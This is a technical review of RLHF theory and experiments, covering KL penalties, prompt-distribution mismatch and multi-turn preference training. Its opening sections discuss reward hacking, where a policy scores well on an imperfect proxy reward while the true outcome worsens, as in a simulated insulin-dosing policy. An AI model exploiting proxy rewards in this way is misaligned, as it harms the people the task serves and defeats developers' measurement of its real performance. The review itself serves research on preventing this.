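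KL( Dπ ‖ Dπ₀ ) = Σ_{x,y} D(x)π(y|x) · log[ D(x)π(y|x) / (D(x)π₀(y|x)) ] = E_{x∼D} [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

When the prompt distribution is fixed, the KL divergence between two policies' joint distributions over prompts and responses equals the average per-prompt divergence, which is what RLHF penalizes. In the example with two prompts, the best policy's divergence from the starting model is 0.11 on the first prompt and 0.50 on the second, so the joint divergence is 0.31 for the 50/50 mix and 0.15 for the 90/10 mix. If the policies received different prompt distributions, the joint divergence would also include the divergence between those distributions, KL(D_π ‖ D_{π₀}), which the RLHF penalty leaves out.

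Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this equivalence to explain why the usual penalty works for RLHF but may fail elsewhere. They study reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on an imperfect reward while doing worse on the true one. In one test, a policy decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with diabetes, under a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on changes in the policy's choices did not improve on the original policy's true reward. A penalty on changes in the joint distribution of states and actions recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved.

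In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't need to test the two penalties separately. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the imperfect substitute. The starting model scored 16.4 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.8. The researchers expect the two penalties to differ once developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

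They also prove a guarantee about the true reward. It uses a different measure of divergence, χ² (chi-squared), which penalises very unusual replies more heavily than KL does. Let c be the correlation between the imperfect reward and the true one on the starting model's output, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · [ gain in imperfect reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ]

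If c is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, an imperfect-reward gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. In general, χ² has to cover states as well as actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can give such a guarantee. Fixed prompts also make χ² an average over prompts, so developers can estimate it from the policy's replies.

Prompt offsets do affect this bound. The correlation is computed over all pairs of prompts and replies, so a reward model that ranks replies correctly but has erratic offsets can have a low c. Shifting both rewards so that each reward averages zero on every prompt would remove the problem without changing either gain.

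### What theorems prove about learning

The formula for π* requires the reward, but developers have only people's choices between responses. Theorems about KL-regularised contextual bandits describe how close developers can get to π* with a given number of these comparisons. These theorems assume that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exogeneity.

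Xiong and colleagues make three further assumptions. First, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and 1. Second, that reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and reply, with limits on the size of the features and weights. Third, the learner can calculate the best policy exactly for any given reward. They define regret as J(π*) − J(π), using the true reward and including the KL term. It applies to the single policy that training produces and doesn't include losses accumulated during training.

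Xiong and colleagues' first theorem covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons. A small dataset leaves the rewards of some replies uncertain, so a learner that picks the highest estimates tends to pick overestimates. To correct for this, the algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. With high probability, the resulting policy is worse than any other policy by at most an amount that depends on how well the data cover that other policy's replies. The comparisons therefore don't need to cover every possible reply, as long as they cover those a good policy would give. One version of the algorithm averages the features over prompts before measuring uncertainty, so it needs D as an input even though the formula for π* doesn't.

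If the learner can ask for new comparisons during training, it can seek out informative ones. For each prompt, it compares a reply from its best current policy with one from a policy chosen for how much the comparison would reveal. Ignoring logarithms and constants, about d²/ε² comparisons are enough for at least one policy produced during training to come within ε of the best, so halving ε takes four times as many. The developers still need a validation set to find out which policy that is. The number of possible replies doesn't appear in this bound, which helps explain how a learner can handle a bandit problem with 10⁴⁷ arms.

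A further theorem adds the assumption that the learner's initial dataset already distinguishes the best policy from some reference policy reasonably well. The learner can then take the second reply from the reference policy instead of searching for informative comparisons. For neural networks, nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty that the other two methods depend on, so practical versions use substitutes such as the disagreement among several reward models.

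*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies a simpler procedure that never explores on purpose. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy writes two or more replies, and a person picks the best one. The learner then refits the reward model to all the choices so far and uses the formula for π* to produce the next policy.

Kang uses "temperature-zero" regret, which ignores the policy's randomness and considers only the reply with the highest learned reward. The regret in one round is the best reply's true reward minus the chosen reply's true reward, averaged over prompts from D. Kang proves that the total regret stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. When people compare two replies at a time, the same result holds for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons in each round.

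Besides independent prompts, the theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model for two or more options, and that the learner always finds the best-fitting reward function. The true reward must be one of the functions the learner considers. These functions must vary continuously with the reply and form a compact set, which means roughly that a finite number of them can approximate the rest. On almost every prompt, one reply must beat all the others by at least some fixed margin.

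Under these conditions, the procedure explores without being designed to. The KL term keeps every reply's probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the starting model, so every reply keeps appearing in the data. Any reward function that ranks a wrong reply first fits the choices measurably worse than the true one, and the chance that it still looks best after t rounds shrinks exponentially with t. The total expected loss is therefore finite.

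The margin assumption is the hardest to accept for language, because changing one comma in the best reply usually produces another that is almost as good. Kang argues that we can often treat imperceptibly different replies as the same. That seems reasonable for replies that differ by a comma, but less so for two good essays that take different approaches.

A constant bound can also be large. If people compare two replies at a time, β is 1 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, Kang's bound is more than a million times the largest possible loss in one round. Losses were far lower in Kang's simulation, which used six possible replies and a reward based on five-dimensional features. They fell almost to zero well before round 100. The simulation drew one reply in each pair from the starting model, which gives the learner more variety than the theorem's procedure does, and tested the learner on prompts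 with a minimum gap between replies.

In earlier theorems, regret for the same procedure is the sum of J(π*) − J(π) over all rounds, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The difference comes from small errors in the policy's probabilities. Kang attributes it to the randomness of the KL-regularised policy, which isn't quite right because π* is equally random and has no regret. For example, suppose the true gap between two replies is 1 and the learned gap is 0.9. The learned reward ranks the right reply first, so temperature-zero regret is zero. But the policy gives that reply a probability of 0.711 instead of 0.731, which lowers J by about 0.001. Doubling the error in the gap makes this loss about four times as large. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t, so the loss in each round shrinks like 1/t, and the sum of these losses grows logarithmically.

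In all of these results, prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, so the prompts in the comparisons collected so far are a fair sample of those still to come. Even an exogenous change, such as the seasonal rush of tax questions, would break this condition. Kang's procedure deploys a new policy in every round but assumes that the next prompt still comes from the same distribution, which is an assumption about people's behaviour as well as the training code.

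## When training prompts differ from users' prompts

Suppose a model doesn't affect what people ask, but its developers trained it on a different mix of prompts from the one its users send. This mismatch would matter little if the policy could choose its replies to each prompt separately, as the formula for π* assumes. A language model can't fully do this because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

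### One probability for two kinds of prompt

Suppose beginners and experts both ask about tax. Beginners want a detailed reply and experts want a short one. The reply a person wants earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. To take sharing to an extreme, let the policy have only one adjustable number, the probability p of giving a detailed reply, which applies to everyone. The starting model gives each kind of reply half the time, and β is 1. If beginners send a share w of the training prompts, the objective is

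J(p) = w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p) − [ p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)) ]

where the part in square brackets is the KL divergence from the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = 2w − 1

With equal numbers of beginners and experts, the best p is 0.50, so training changes nothing. If 90% of the training prompts come from beginners, the best p is 0.69, and experts get the reply they want only 31% of the time, down from 50% before training. A policy that could treat the two groups separately would give each group the reply it wants 73% of the time, whatever the mix.

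If 90% of the actual users are experts, this policy earns an average reward of 0.35, while the starting model would earn 0.50. The training program has already found the best p for its prompts, so collecting more prompts in the same proportions wouldn't help.

For other values of β, the right-hand side becomes (2w − 1)/β, so a weaker KL penalty makes the mix matter more. With β = 0.1, a beginner share of 55% gives p = 0.73, and a share of 90% gives p above 0.999.

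A real language model has billions of parameters and can often tell a beginner from an expert by their wording, so it should do much better than this. The reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3 suggest that some conflict remains. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model only on prompts with explicit constraints of the kind the IFEval benchmark checks. Its IFEval scores rose, but its scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell. A model trained on a mix of domains did about as well on IFEval and kept its high AlpacaEval scores.

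The mix changed more than the prompts, though, because it also added a language model to judge general replies. Ettinger and colleagues credit this judge with keeping the chat replies well formed. In each domain, the mixed run received less reward during training than a run on that domain alone, but it did no worse on benchmarks. They suggest that mixing may make it harder for a policy to exploit the flaws in any one reward.

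### What coverage guarantees

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a bound on how much a policy can lose when the prompts change. Let D be the distribution of training prompts and D′ the distribution of users' prompts. The bound depends on the largest ratio between them:

C = maxₓ D′(x)/D(x)

To see why, let g(x) be the true reward that the trained policy loses on prompt x compared with the best possible policy. This loss is never negative, because no policy beats the best one on any prompt. Therefore

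E_{x∼D′} [ g(x) ] = E_{x∼D} [ (D′(x)/D(x)) · g(x) ] ≤ C · E_{x∼D} [ g(x) ]

So the average loss on users' prompts is at most C times the average loss on training prompts. For the algorithm that Liu and colleagues study, the loss on training prompts shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of human comparisons, so the loss on users' prompts shrinks at least as fast as C/√N.

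If 90% of training prompts come from beginners and 10% from experts, while users' prompts are evenly split, the ratios are 0.56 for beginners and 5 for experts, so C is 5. The developers would need 25 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee for users as for the training mix. The loss can in fact be five times as large. If the policy is perfect for beginners and loses 0.1 on each expert prompt, its average loss is 0.01 on the training mix and 0.05 on the users' mix.

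If users send a type of prompt that never appears in training, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is too pessimistic when the missing type is rare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the missing type makes up 1% of users' prompts, it can add at most 0.01 to the average loss, and we can apply the bound to the other 99%. But people who send only the missing type of prompt get no useful guarantee.

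Including some prompts of every type in training keeps C finite. If each type makes up at least 1% of the training prompts, and the proportions within each type match those among users' prompts, C can't exceed 100. That is a weak guarantee, since making up for a ratio of 100 could take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

The theorem doesn't help with the shared policy from the tax example. Liu and colleagues allow the policy to choose its replies to each prompt separately, as long as it uses only replies that the starting model could give. Under this assumption, more comparisons can bring the training loss towards zero. The shared policy with p = 0.69 has a loss of 0.35 on its own training mix, which more data doesn't reduce. Its loss on an even mix is 0.50, well within the theorem's factor of five.

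Developers can't measure C directly because they don't know the probability of any particular prompt under either distribution. For rough evidence, Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, reduced each list to two coordinates, and plotted the training prompts alongside those from two chat benchmarks. They concluded that the training prompts approximately covered the benchmarks. But prompts that are close together in the plot can be far apart in the original 1,536 dimensions, and overlap alone doesn't show that the ratio is small.

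Like Xiong and colleagues' theorem about a fixed set of comparisons, theirs requires the comparisons to cover the replies that a good policy would give. Roughly, any reward model that misjudges those replies must also make noticeable errors on the comparisons. This is a separate condition because the prompts in the comparisons can differ from those used to train the policy. Sharing parameters can help, because if the same few features determine the reward for tax and pension questions, comparisons on tax can reveal errors on pensions. C doesn't account for this, so a policy may do well on a missing type of prompt even though the bound is infinite.

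### Adding prompts without human labels

Standard RLHF can train the policy on extra prompts that have no human comparisons, which is useful because comparisons are expensive and prompts alone are cheap. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could also make good use of unlabelled prompts by judging its own replies to them.

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, tested the value of extra prompts on small artificial bandit problems where they knew the true reward. They compared three methods:

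- DPO, which uses only the prompts and replies in the comparisons.
- Training with a reward model on the same prompts, but considering every possible reply.
- Training with the same reward model on a larger set of new, unlabelled prompts.

In the simplest test, a prompt is a number between 0 and 1, there are four possible replies, and the learner gets 20 comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. The policy uses the same features as the reward model in one version of this test and different features in another. A third test uses neural networks, with 50 numbers in each prompt, ten possible replies and 50 comparisons. The table shows how far each method's average reward fell short of the best policy's. The last method used ten unlabelled prompts per comparison.

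| Test | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear tests, most of the improvement came from considering every reply to the original prompts, and the new prompts added little. With neural networks, the new prompts reduced the shortfall from 0.323 to 0.186. Just two new prompts per comparison were enough to reduce it to 0.197.

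Li and colleagues explain these results by separating the error into three parts. The reward model may be wrong, the data may contain too few replies to each prompt, or there may be too few prompts. Without a KL penalty, if these errors are at most εᵣ, εₐ and εₛ respectively, a policy trained only on the recorded replies falls short of the best policy by at most 2εᵣ + 2εₐ + 2εₛ. Considering every possible reply removes εₐ, and adding prompts reduces εₛ.

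The new prompts came from the same distribution as the test prompts, so this experiment shows the effect of having too few prompts rather than the wrong mix. If the extra prompts had come from only half of the range, adding more wouldn't have eliminated εₛ. Extra prompts also don't reduce εᵣ. A reward model that scores long answers higher on every prompt will train the policy to write long answers to the new prompts too.

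Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a similar experiment on a language model with 13 billion parameters. Using unlabelled prompts that better matched the test questions improved performance when the goal was a single domain, such as mathematics, but had little or no effect on the average across all their benchmarks. Of the four parts of training they varied, better preference data helped most and extra unlabelled prompts helped least.

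### Training on one group and testing on another

The largest direct test of mismatched user prompts is in Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They introduce a framework called LENS and apply it to about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, using only the first prompt and reply from each. WildChat's users aren't typical of chatbot users in general.

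They divided these prompts by time, user group and place. For time, they used 12 equal batches, which they call months. They grouped users by how early they started using the chatbot and how many prompts they sent per day, treating each IP address as a user. The places were nine cities, states and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California.

For the user groups, each comparison worked like this:

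1. Seegmiller and Preum picked a target group, such as heavy users who had joined late.
2. They trained one copy of a base model on 10,000 prompts from that group, with the logged replies as the answers to imitate. They call this copy the oracle.
3. They trained another copy in the same way on 10,000 prompts from a different group.
4. Both copies answered 100 new prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better or called a tie.

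The comparisons for time and place were similar. In total, the study covers 192 pairings of training and target prompts. Training three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models.

| Difference between training and target prompts | Pairings | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
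| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%. (For user groups, Seegmiller and Preum give both 87% and 88%.) These figures are the share of head-to-head comparisons the model lost, not how much worse it became or how many of its answers were bad. A model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the result for time is a fairly modest disadvantage.

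The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided, and how much the prompts differ doesn't fully explain why. Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with MAUVE, which scores two collections of text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more similar text. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, those from different times 0.54, and those from different places only 0.05. User groups had the most similar prompts of the three, but their loss rate was almost as high as that for places.

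Part of the explanation may be that the time comparisons are less demanding. For a target of month 5, the oracle is trained on prompts from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of them are from the target month. If the other model is trained on prompts from months 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's prompts come from those same months. The user groups don't overlap in this way.

Differences in the quality of the groups' training replies can't alone explain the result. The 56 pairings cover every pair of the eight user groups in both directions. If one group's logged replies were better, a model trained on them should also do well on other groups' prompts, but models almost never won on prompts from a group they weren't trained on.

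A more likely factor is that the oracle was trained on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they found that heavy users often sent variations on a template, so the oracle could have been trained on something very close to a test prompt. Prompts from the same place may also be this similar. Two of their examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports in nearly the same words. A test that put different people from the same group into the training and test sets would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar users and how much from unfamiliar groups.

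These numbers are also hard to carry over to RLHF. The models learned through supervised fine-tuning on one logged reply per prompt, with no comparisons, reward model or KL penalty. Each started from a base model and trained on only a few thousand prompts from a narrow source, whereas developers usually start RLHF from a model that has already learned to follow many kinds of instructions. Seegmiller and Preum mention that they didn't look closely at training on a mix of groups, which is what most developers do. Their experiment gives a good reason to test a model on prompts from people who are missing from its training data, but it doesn't show how much worse an RLHF model will do on those prompts.

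### Changing the mix in preference training

Comparing preference datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts either, because the replies and judgements differ too. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), their model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. They think the voters generally preferred more toxic replies. If so, the same prompts with different judges might not have caused the drop. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five DPO datasets under the same training procedure, but their replies and judgements still differ along with their prompts.

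Ettinger and colleagues varied the mix more directly while developing the preference data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning version. They started with 50,000 examples from a base mix and added 50,000 from a single domain. Adding code prompts lowered the model's scores on code, so developers can't assume that adding prompts from a domain will improve performance there. The comparisons on code prompts may have rewarded something other than correct code.

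*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the same institute, reports that DPO improved with more unique prompts. Reusing the same prompts with different replies didn't clearly help. New prompts also gave better results than prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning.

Other researchers select prompts by how much a model learns from them. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each prompt by how much the probability of preferring one reply over another varies across pairs of replies. If all the replies are equally good, every probability is one half and the score is zero. Training on the highest-scoring prompts worked as well as training on randomly selected ones, and often better.

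*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) instead calls a prompt difficult if the model's replies to it have a low average reward, and finds that difficult prompts contribute little to alignment. Unlike preference variance, this measure depends on the prompt offset f(x), so a prompt may look difficult only because the reward model happens to give low scores to all replies to that prompt.

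Selecting prompts in either way can make the mix less like what users send. That may be worthwhile if the model learns more from the selected prompts and applies what it learns to the rest. But if a selection rule removes everything that some group of users asks, C becomes infinite, and a better average benchmark score may not reveal the harm to that group.

Developers who don't know what mix to expect can also train for the worst case within a range of mixes. In the tax example, suppose they think beginners will send between 80% and 100% of prompts. For any p above one half, the worst case is an 80% share, so the best choice is p = 0.65. If the actual share is 90%, J is only about 0.004 lower than it would be with p = 0.69. If they want protection against every possible mix, the best choice is p = 0.50, which leaves the model unchanged.

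Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025) apply this idea to RLHF and DPO in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They trained on one collection of preference data and tested on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on some tasks such as reasoning, and robust training also improved the policies.

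## When a reply shapes the next prompt in a conversation

Developers can add missing groups of users to a training mix, but a stored list of prompts still can't include messages that people would write only in response to the new policy. If a user asks for a holiday itinerary and the model asks about her budget, her next prompt will probably be a number. If the model gives her a finished itinerary instead, she may complain that it is too expensive.

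Let u₁ be the user's opening message, which is also the first prompt, x₁. The policy replies with y₁ and the user answers with u₂. The second prompt, x₂, is the transcript so far: u₁, y₁ and u₂. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, treat such a conversation as an MDP whose states are transcripts and whose actions are complete replies. The user's next message comes from a distribution T that depends on both. The probability of a particular second prompt is

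D₂(x₂) = D(u₁) · π(y₁|u₁) · T(u₂|u₁, y₁)

The policy π is one of the factors in the distribution of the second prompt, x₂, so that prompt and every later one are endogenous. Only the opening message can be exogenous. This holds even if the user wrote all her questions in advance and ignores the answers, because x₂ contains the model's first reply, y₁, as well as her next question.

The aim is now to maximise the average total reward over the whole conversation. A stored list of prompts can't show how the policy affects later messages, but developers can get around this by running complete conversations. The log-probability of a conversation is

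log D(u₁) + Σₕ log π(yₕ|xₕ) + Σₕ log T(uₕ₊₁|xₕ, yₕ)

Changing the policy's parameters changes only the middle sum, so training doesn't require a formula for the user's behaviour. The training program can run many conversations, which requires someone or something to play the user, and then make the replies in the high-scoring ones more likely.

### An offset that changes the best reply

When each reply ends the interaction, adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a given prompt doesn't change the best policy. In a conversation, it can change which reply is best, because earlier replies affect which prompts come next.

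In the holiday example, let reply a be the question about the budget and reply b the finished itinerary. Reply a earns 0 and leads to prompt E, in which the user states her budget. Reply b earns 0.5 and leads to prompt H, in which she asks for changes. The best next reply earns 1 at either prompt, and then the conversation ends.

| Offset on E | Total if the policy chooses a | Total if the policy chooses b | Best choice |
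|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | b |
| 1 | 0 + (1 + 1) = 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | a |

Both reward functions fit every same-prompt comparison equally well, because they give the same gap between a and b at the opening and the offset cancels in any comparison between two replies to E. More comparisons of this kind would never show which reward function is right.

The missing offset on E matters to the user because it represents how much better it is to be planning from a known budget than repairing a bad guess. People who compare two replies to E, or two replies to H, are never asked about that difference. Single-reply training does not need this information because its policy cannot influence whether E or H comes next.

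Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this kind of ambiguity. Data are sufficient for a task if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result, even if the data don't determine the reward. For example, potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal in an MDP. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states.

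In an undiscounted conversation, these additions cancel from one turn to the next and leave −Φ(x₁), which is the same for every reply to the opening. The offset on E doesn't cancel this way. To make it harmless, we would also have to subtract 1 from the reward for reply a. People's choices would then rule out the new reward function, since it predicts that b beats a 82% of the time at the opening, while the original predicts 62%.

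People can distinguish between possible offsets by comparing whole conversations that start from the same opening. If the Bradley–Terry model applies to total rewards, the conversation through b wins 62% of the time with no offset and 38% with an offset of 1 on E. Enough comparisons between all the conversations that might follow an opening determine the total reward up to an amount that depends only on the opening. If the opening is exogenous, no policy can change the average of that amount.

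### Preferences between conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) train policies on preferences between whole conversations. They argue that judging each turn separately can mislead. If a chatbot doesn't know enough to answer well, asking for more details may be better than answering directly, even though a direct answer usually looks better. A rater can't tell whether asking was better without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

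Their main test, Education Dialogue, has a teacher explain a topic to a student who prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion. The teacher doesn't know the preference at the start. Google's Gemini model wrote complete dialogues, and the researchers trained one small model on the teacher's side and another on the student's. They then improved the teacher model, which was the policy, while the student model supplied the next messages. Gemini also supplied the preference labels, so no people took part.

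The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons between two replies at the same point in a conversation. The judge was told to consider the replies' effect on the whole conversation. RLHF on whole conversations beat this baseline in 82% of comparisons with 3-billion-parameter models, but in only 55% with 770-million-parameter models.

Shani and colleagues also propose an algorithm, MTPO, that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between policies. The better of its two versions beat RLHF applied to whole conversations 86% of the time with the larger models and 71% with the smaller ones. So part of the improvement came from replacing the reward model, and the rest came from judging whole conversations.

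Another baseline continued the conversation from each of two replies and compared the endings. It still learned from one turn at a time, and RLHF on whole conversations beat it 59% of the time, according to a smaller judge model. Shani and colleagues suggest that such comparisons go out of date during training, because they measure what a reply leads to when the old policy continues the conversation, and the new policy may continue it differently.

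The researchers acknowledge that the goal in Education Dialogue is to match a language model's preferences rather than people's. In their second test, a car dealer negotiates with a simulated customer. The reward is an objective score, the sale price, which the dealer can raise only by changing what the customer agrees to. Trained on preference data, MTPO averaged 58.6 and RLHF 53.2, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4.

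### Why DPO's constants stop cancelling

DPO relies on the constant β log Z(x) cancelling between two replies to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that with only one reply per prompt, the constant remains and the algorithm has to learn it.

Pairs of whole conversations cause a different problem. Let V(x) be the best total the policy can expect from prompt x onwards, after KL penalties. For a single reply, V(x) is β log Z(x). In a conversation, the value of a reply includes the average V of the prompts it may lead to, so the formula for the reward becomes

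r(xₕ, yₕ) = β log[ π*(yₕ|xₕ)/π₀(yₕ|xₕ) ] + V(xₕ) − E[ V(xₕ₊₁) | xₕ, yₕ ]

The last term is an average over what the user might say next, and it is zero after the final reply. Adding up the rewards over the whole conversation gives

total reward = β Σₕ log[ π*(yₕ|xₕ)/π₀(yₕ|xₕ) ] + V(x₁) + Σₕ ( V(xₕ₊₁) − E[ V(xₕ₊₁) | xₕ, yₕ ] )

where the last sum runs over every turn except the final one. V(x₁) cancels when the two conversations share an opening. The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the user's actual messages were than the average for those replies. If each reply completely determined the next message, the luck would be zero and DPO could compare whole conversations. Gao and colleagues note that the proof extending DPO to many steps relies on this. Users are less predictable, and the luck in one conversation generally doesn't cancel the luck in another.

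Chance differences in the user's messages can distort what DPO learns even if they average out to zero. Suppose one reply leads to conversations worth 2 points more on average than another's, and chance raises or lowers this gap by 2 equally often. People prefer the better reply's conversation 98% of the time when the gap is 4 and 50% of the time when it is zero, or 74% overall. If DPO has to explain all these choices with one gap between the two replies, it learns a gap of about 1.05 instead of 2. A reward model that reads the full transcript can attribute the chance variation to the user's messages, because it scores those messages too.

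Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, deal with the constants by changing the penalty. They compare how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, rather than the two policies' replies at each state. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this kind of joint comparison to guard against reward hacking. The new penalty has only one normalising constant for the whole problem. That constant would appear more times in a longer conversation than in a shorter one, so Shi and colleagues also adjust for length.

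The resulting method, DMPO, resembles DPO summed over turns, with more weight on earlier turns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five turns, the first reply has a weight of 1 and the fifth 0.16. Shi and colleagues report that DMPO outperformed the alternatives they tried on three simulated agent tasks: online shopping, science experiments and household chores.

The DMPO paper also acknowledges that its method is an approximation. The derivation assumes that a policy can produce the ideal frequencies of states and actions, which may be impossible. For example, if conversations score highly when the user says thank you, users say it more often in the ideal solution. The policy can make thanks more likely by being helpful, but it can't write the user's messages, so it may not be able to reach the ideal frequency.

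### Training on someone else's conversations

Many projects avoid multi-turn training by splitting logged conversations into single prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. When people compare replies at every turn, the conversation continues from the reply they chose, and each turn later becomes a separate training prompt. The book warns that this can bias the data if developers aren't careful. One likely reason is that every earlier reply in these transcripts won a comparison, whereas a deployed model also has to continue from its bad replies.

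Gao and colleagues call the general problem covariate shift. A policy trained on logged histories learns to continue conversations that another model began. If that model made a mistake in 10% of its first replies and the new policy makes one in 40%, the new policy will need to recover from mistakes four times as often in use as in training.

Their algorithm, REFUEL, extends REBEL, a single-turn method by several of the same researchers. One round of training works like this:

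1. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user, starting from a stored opening prompt.
2. The program goes back to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write a different reply, and continues this second conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, measured relative to the current policy, matches the gap between the scores.

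Going back to the same turn again provides two replies to the same prompt, as DPO needs, so the constant cancels. The last step fits the difference in scores by least squares, which estimates an average, so the randomness in the user's replies also averages out. A program can easily give a language model the same partial transcript twice, but this would be much harder with a person, who would remember the first reply.

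Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in this way, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulating the user. They also trained versions that used REBEL's update on logged histories, or only on the last reply. GPT-4 compared each version's conversations with those of the original model, using 500 test prompts.

| Replies trained | Histories | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
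|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Logged | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last only | Policy's own | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Every turn | Logged | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Every turn (REFUEL) | Policy's own | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training only the last reply on logged histories gave the best replies at turn 1 and the worst at turn 5. Using the policy's own histories added 2.7 points to the average, and so did training every turn. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The ten-point gap at turn 5 between the first and last rows is less likely to be.

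By turn 5, REFUEL's small model also had a higher win rate than the 70-billion-parameter model, 58.6% against 55.4%. But the test used the same simulated user as REFUEL's training, which may explain part of the difference.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing datasets and asked them in order whatever the policy replied, so the policy couldn't influence the user. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model, while the version that trained only the last reply on logged histories won 70.4%. On the other dataset, the figures were 82.8% and 79.6%. So a policy can benefit from training on its own histories even when users' questions are exogenous, because those histories still contain its earlier replies.

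When every turn was trained on logged histories, the policy won a surprisingly low 34.4% of comparisons on the first of these datasets. So letting a policy look ahead from someone else's conversations doesn't reliably help, though it did help when the simulated user could respond.

Gao and colleagues also prove that some policy from the training run will do nearly as well as any comparison policy whose conversations the training data cover. Coverage depends on the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy reaches a given transcript to how often the policy in training does. This is like the ratio between users' prompts and training prompts, except that the policy in training determines its own coverage. A policy that never asks clarifying questions collects no data on how people answer them, so the theorem gives no guarantee about how it compares with a policy that does ask.

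### Looking a few turns ahead

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) train a model to consider how its reply will affect the rest of the conversation. They score a reply by continuing the conversation after it. In their main experiments, they sample three continuations of up to two further turns and average their scores. Each score combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was.

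One of their examples closely resembles the choice between a budget question and a finished itinerary. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. One reply is code based on a guess, and another is a question about what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, which turns out to be wrong. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the question, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

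Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate the user. They gave it the goal, such as a finished article or the answer to a maths problem, and instructed it to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying the goal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and compared it with the original, which they tested with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions.

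| Task and measure | Original | Original with prompt | Best-performing trained version overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
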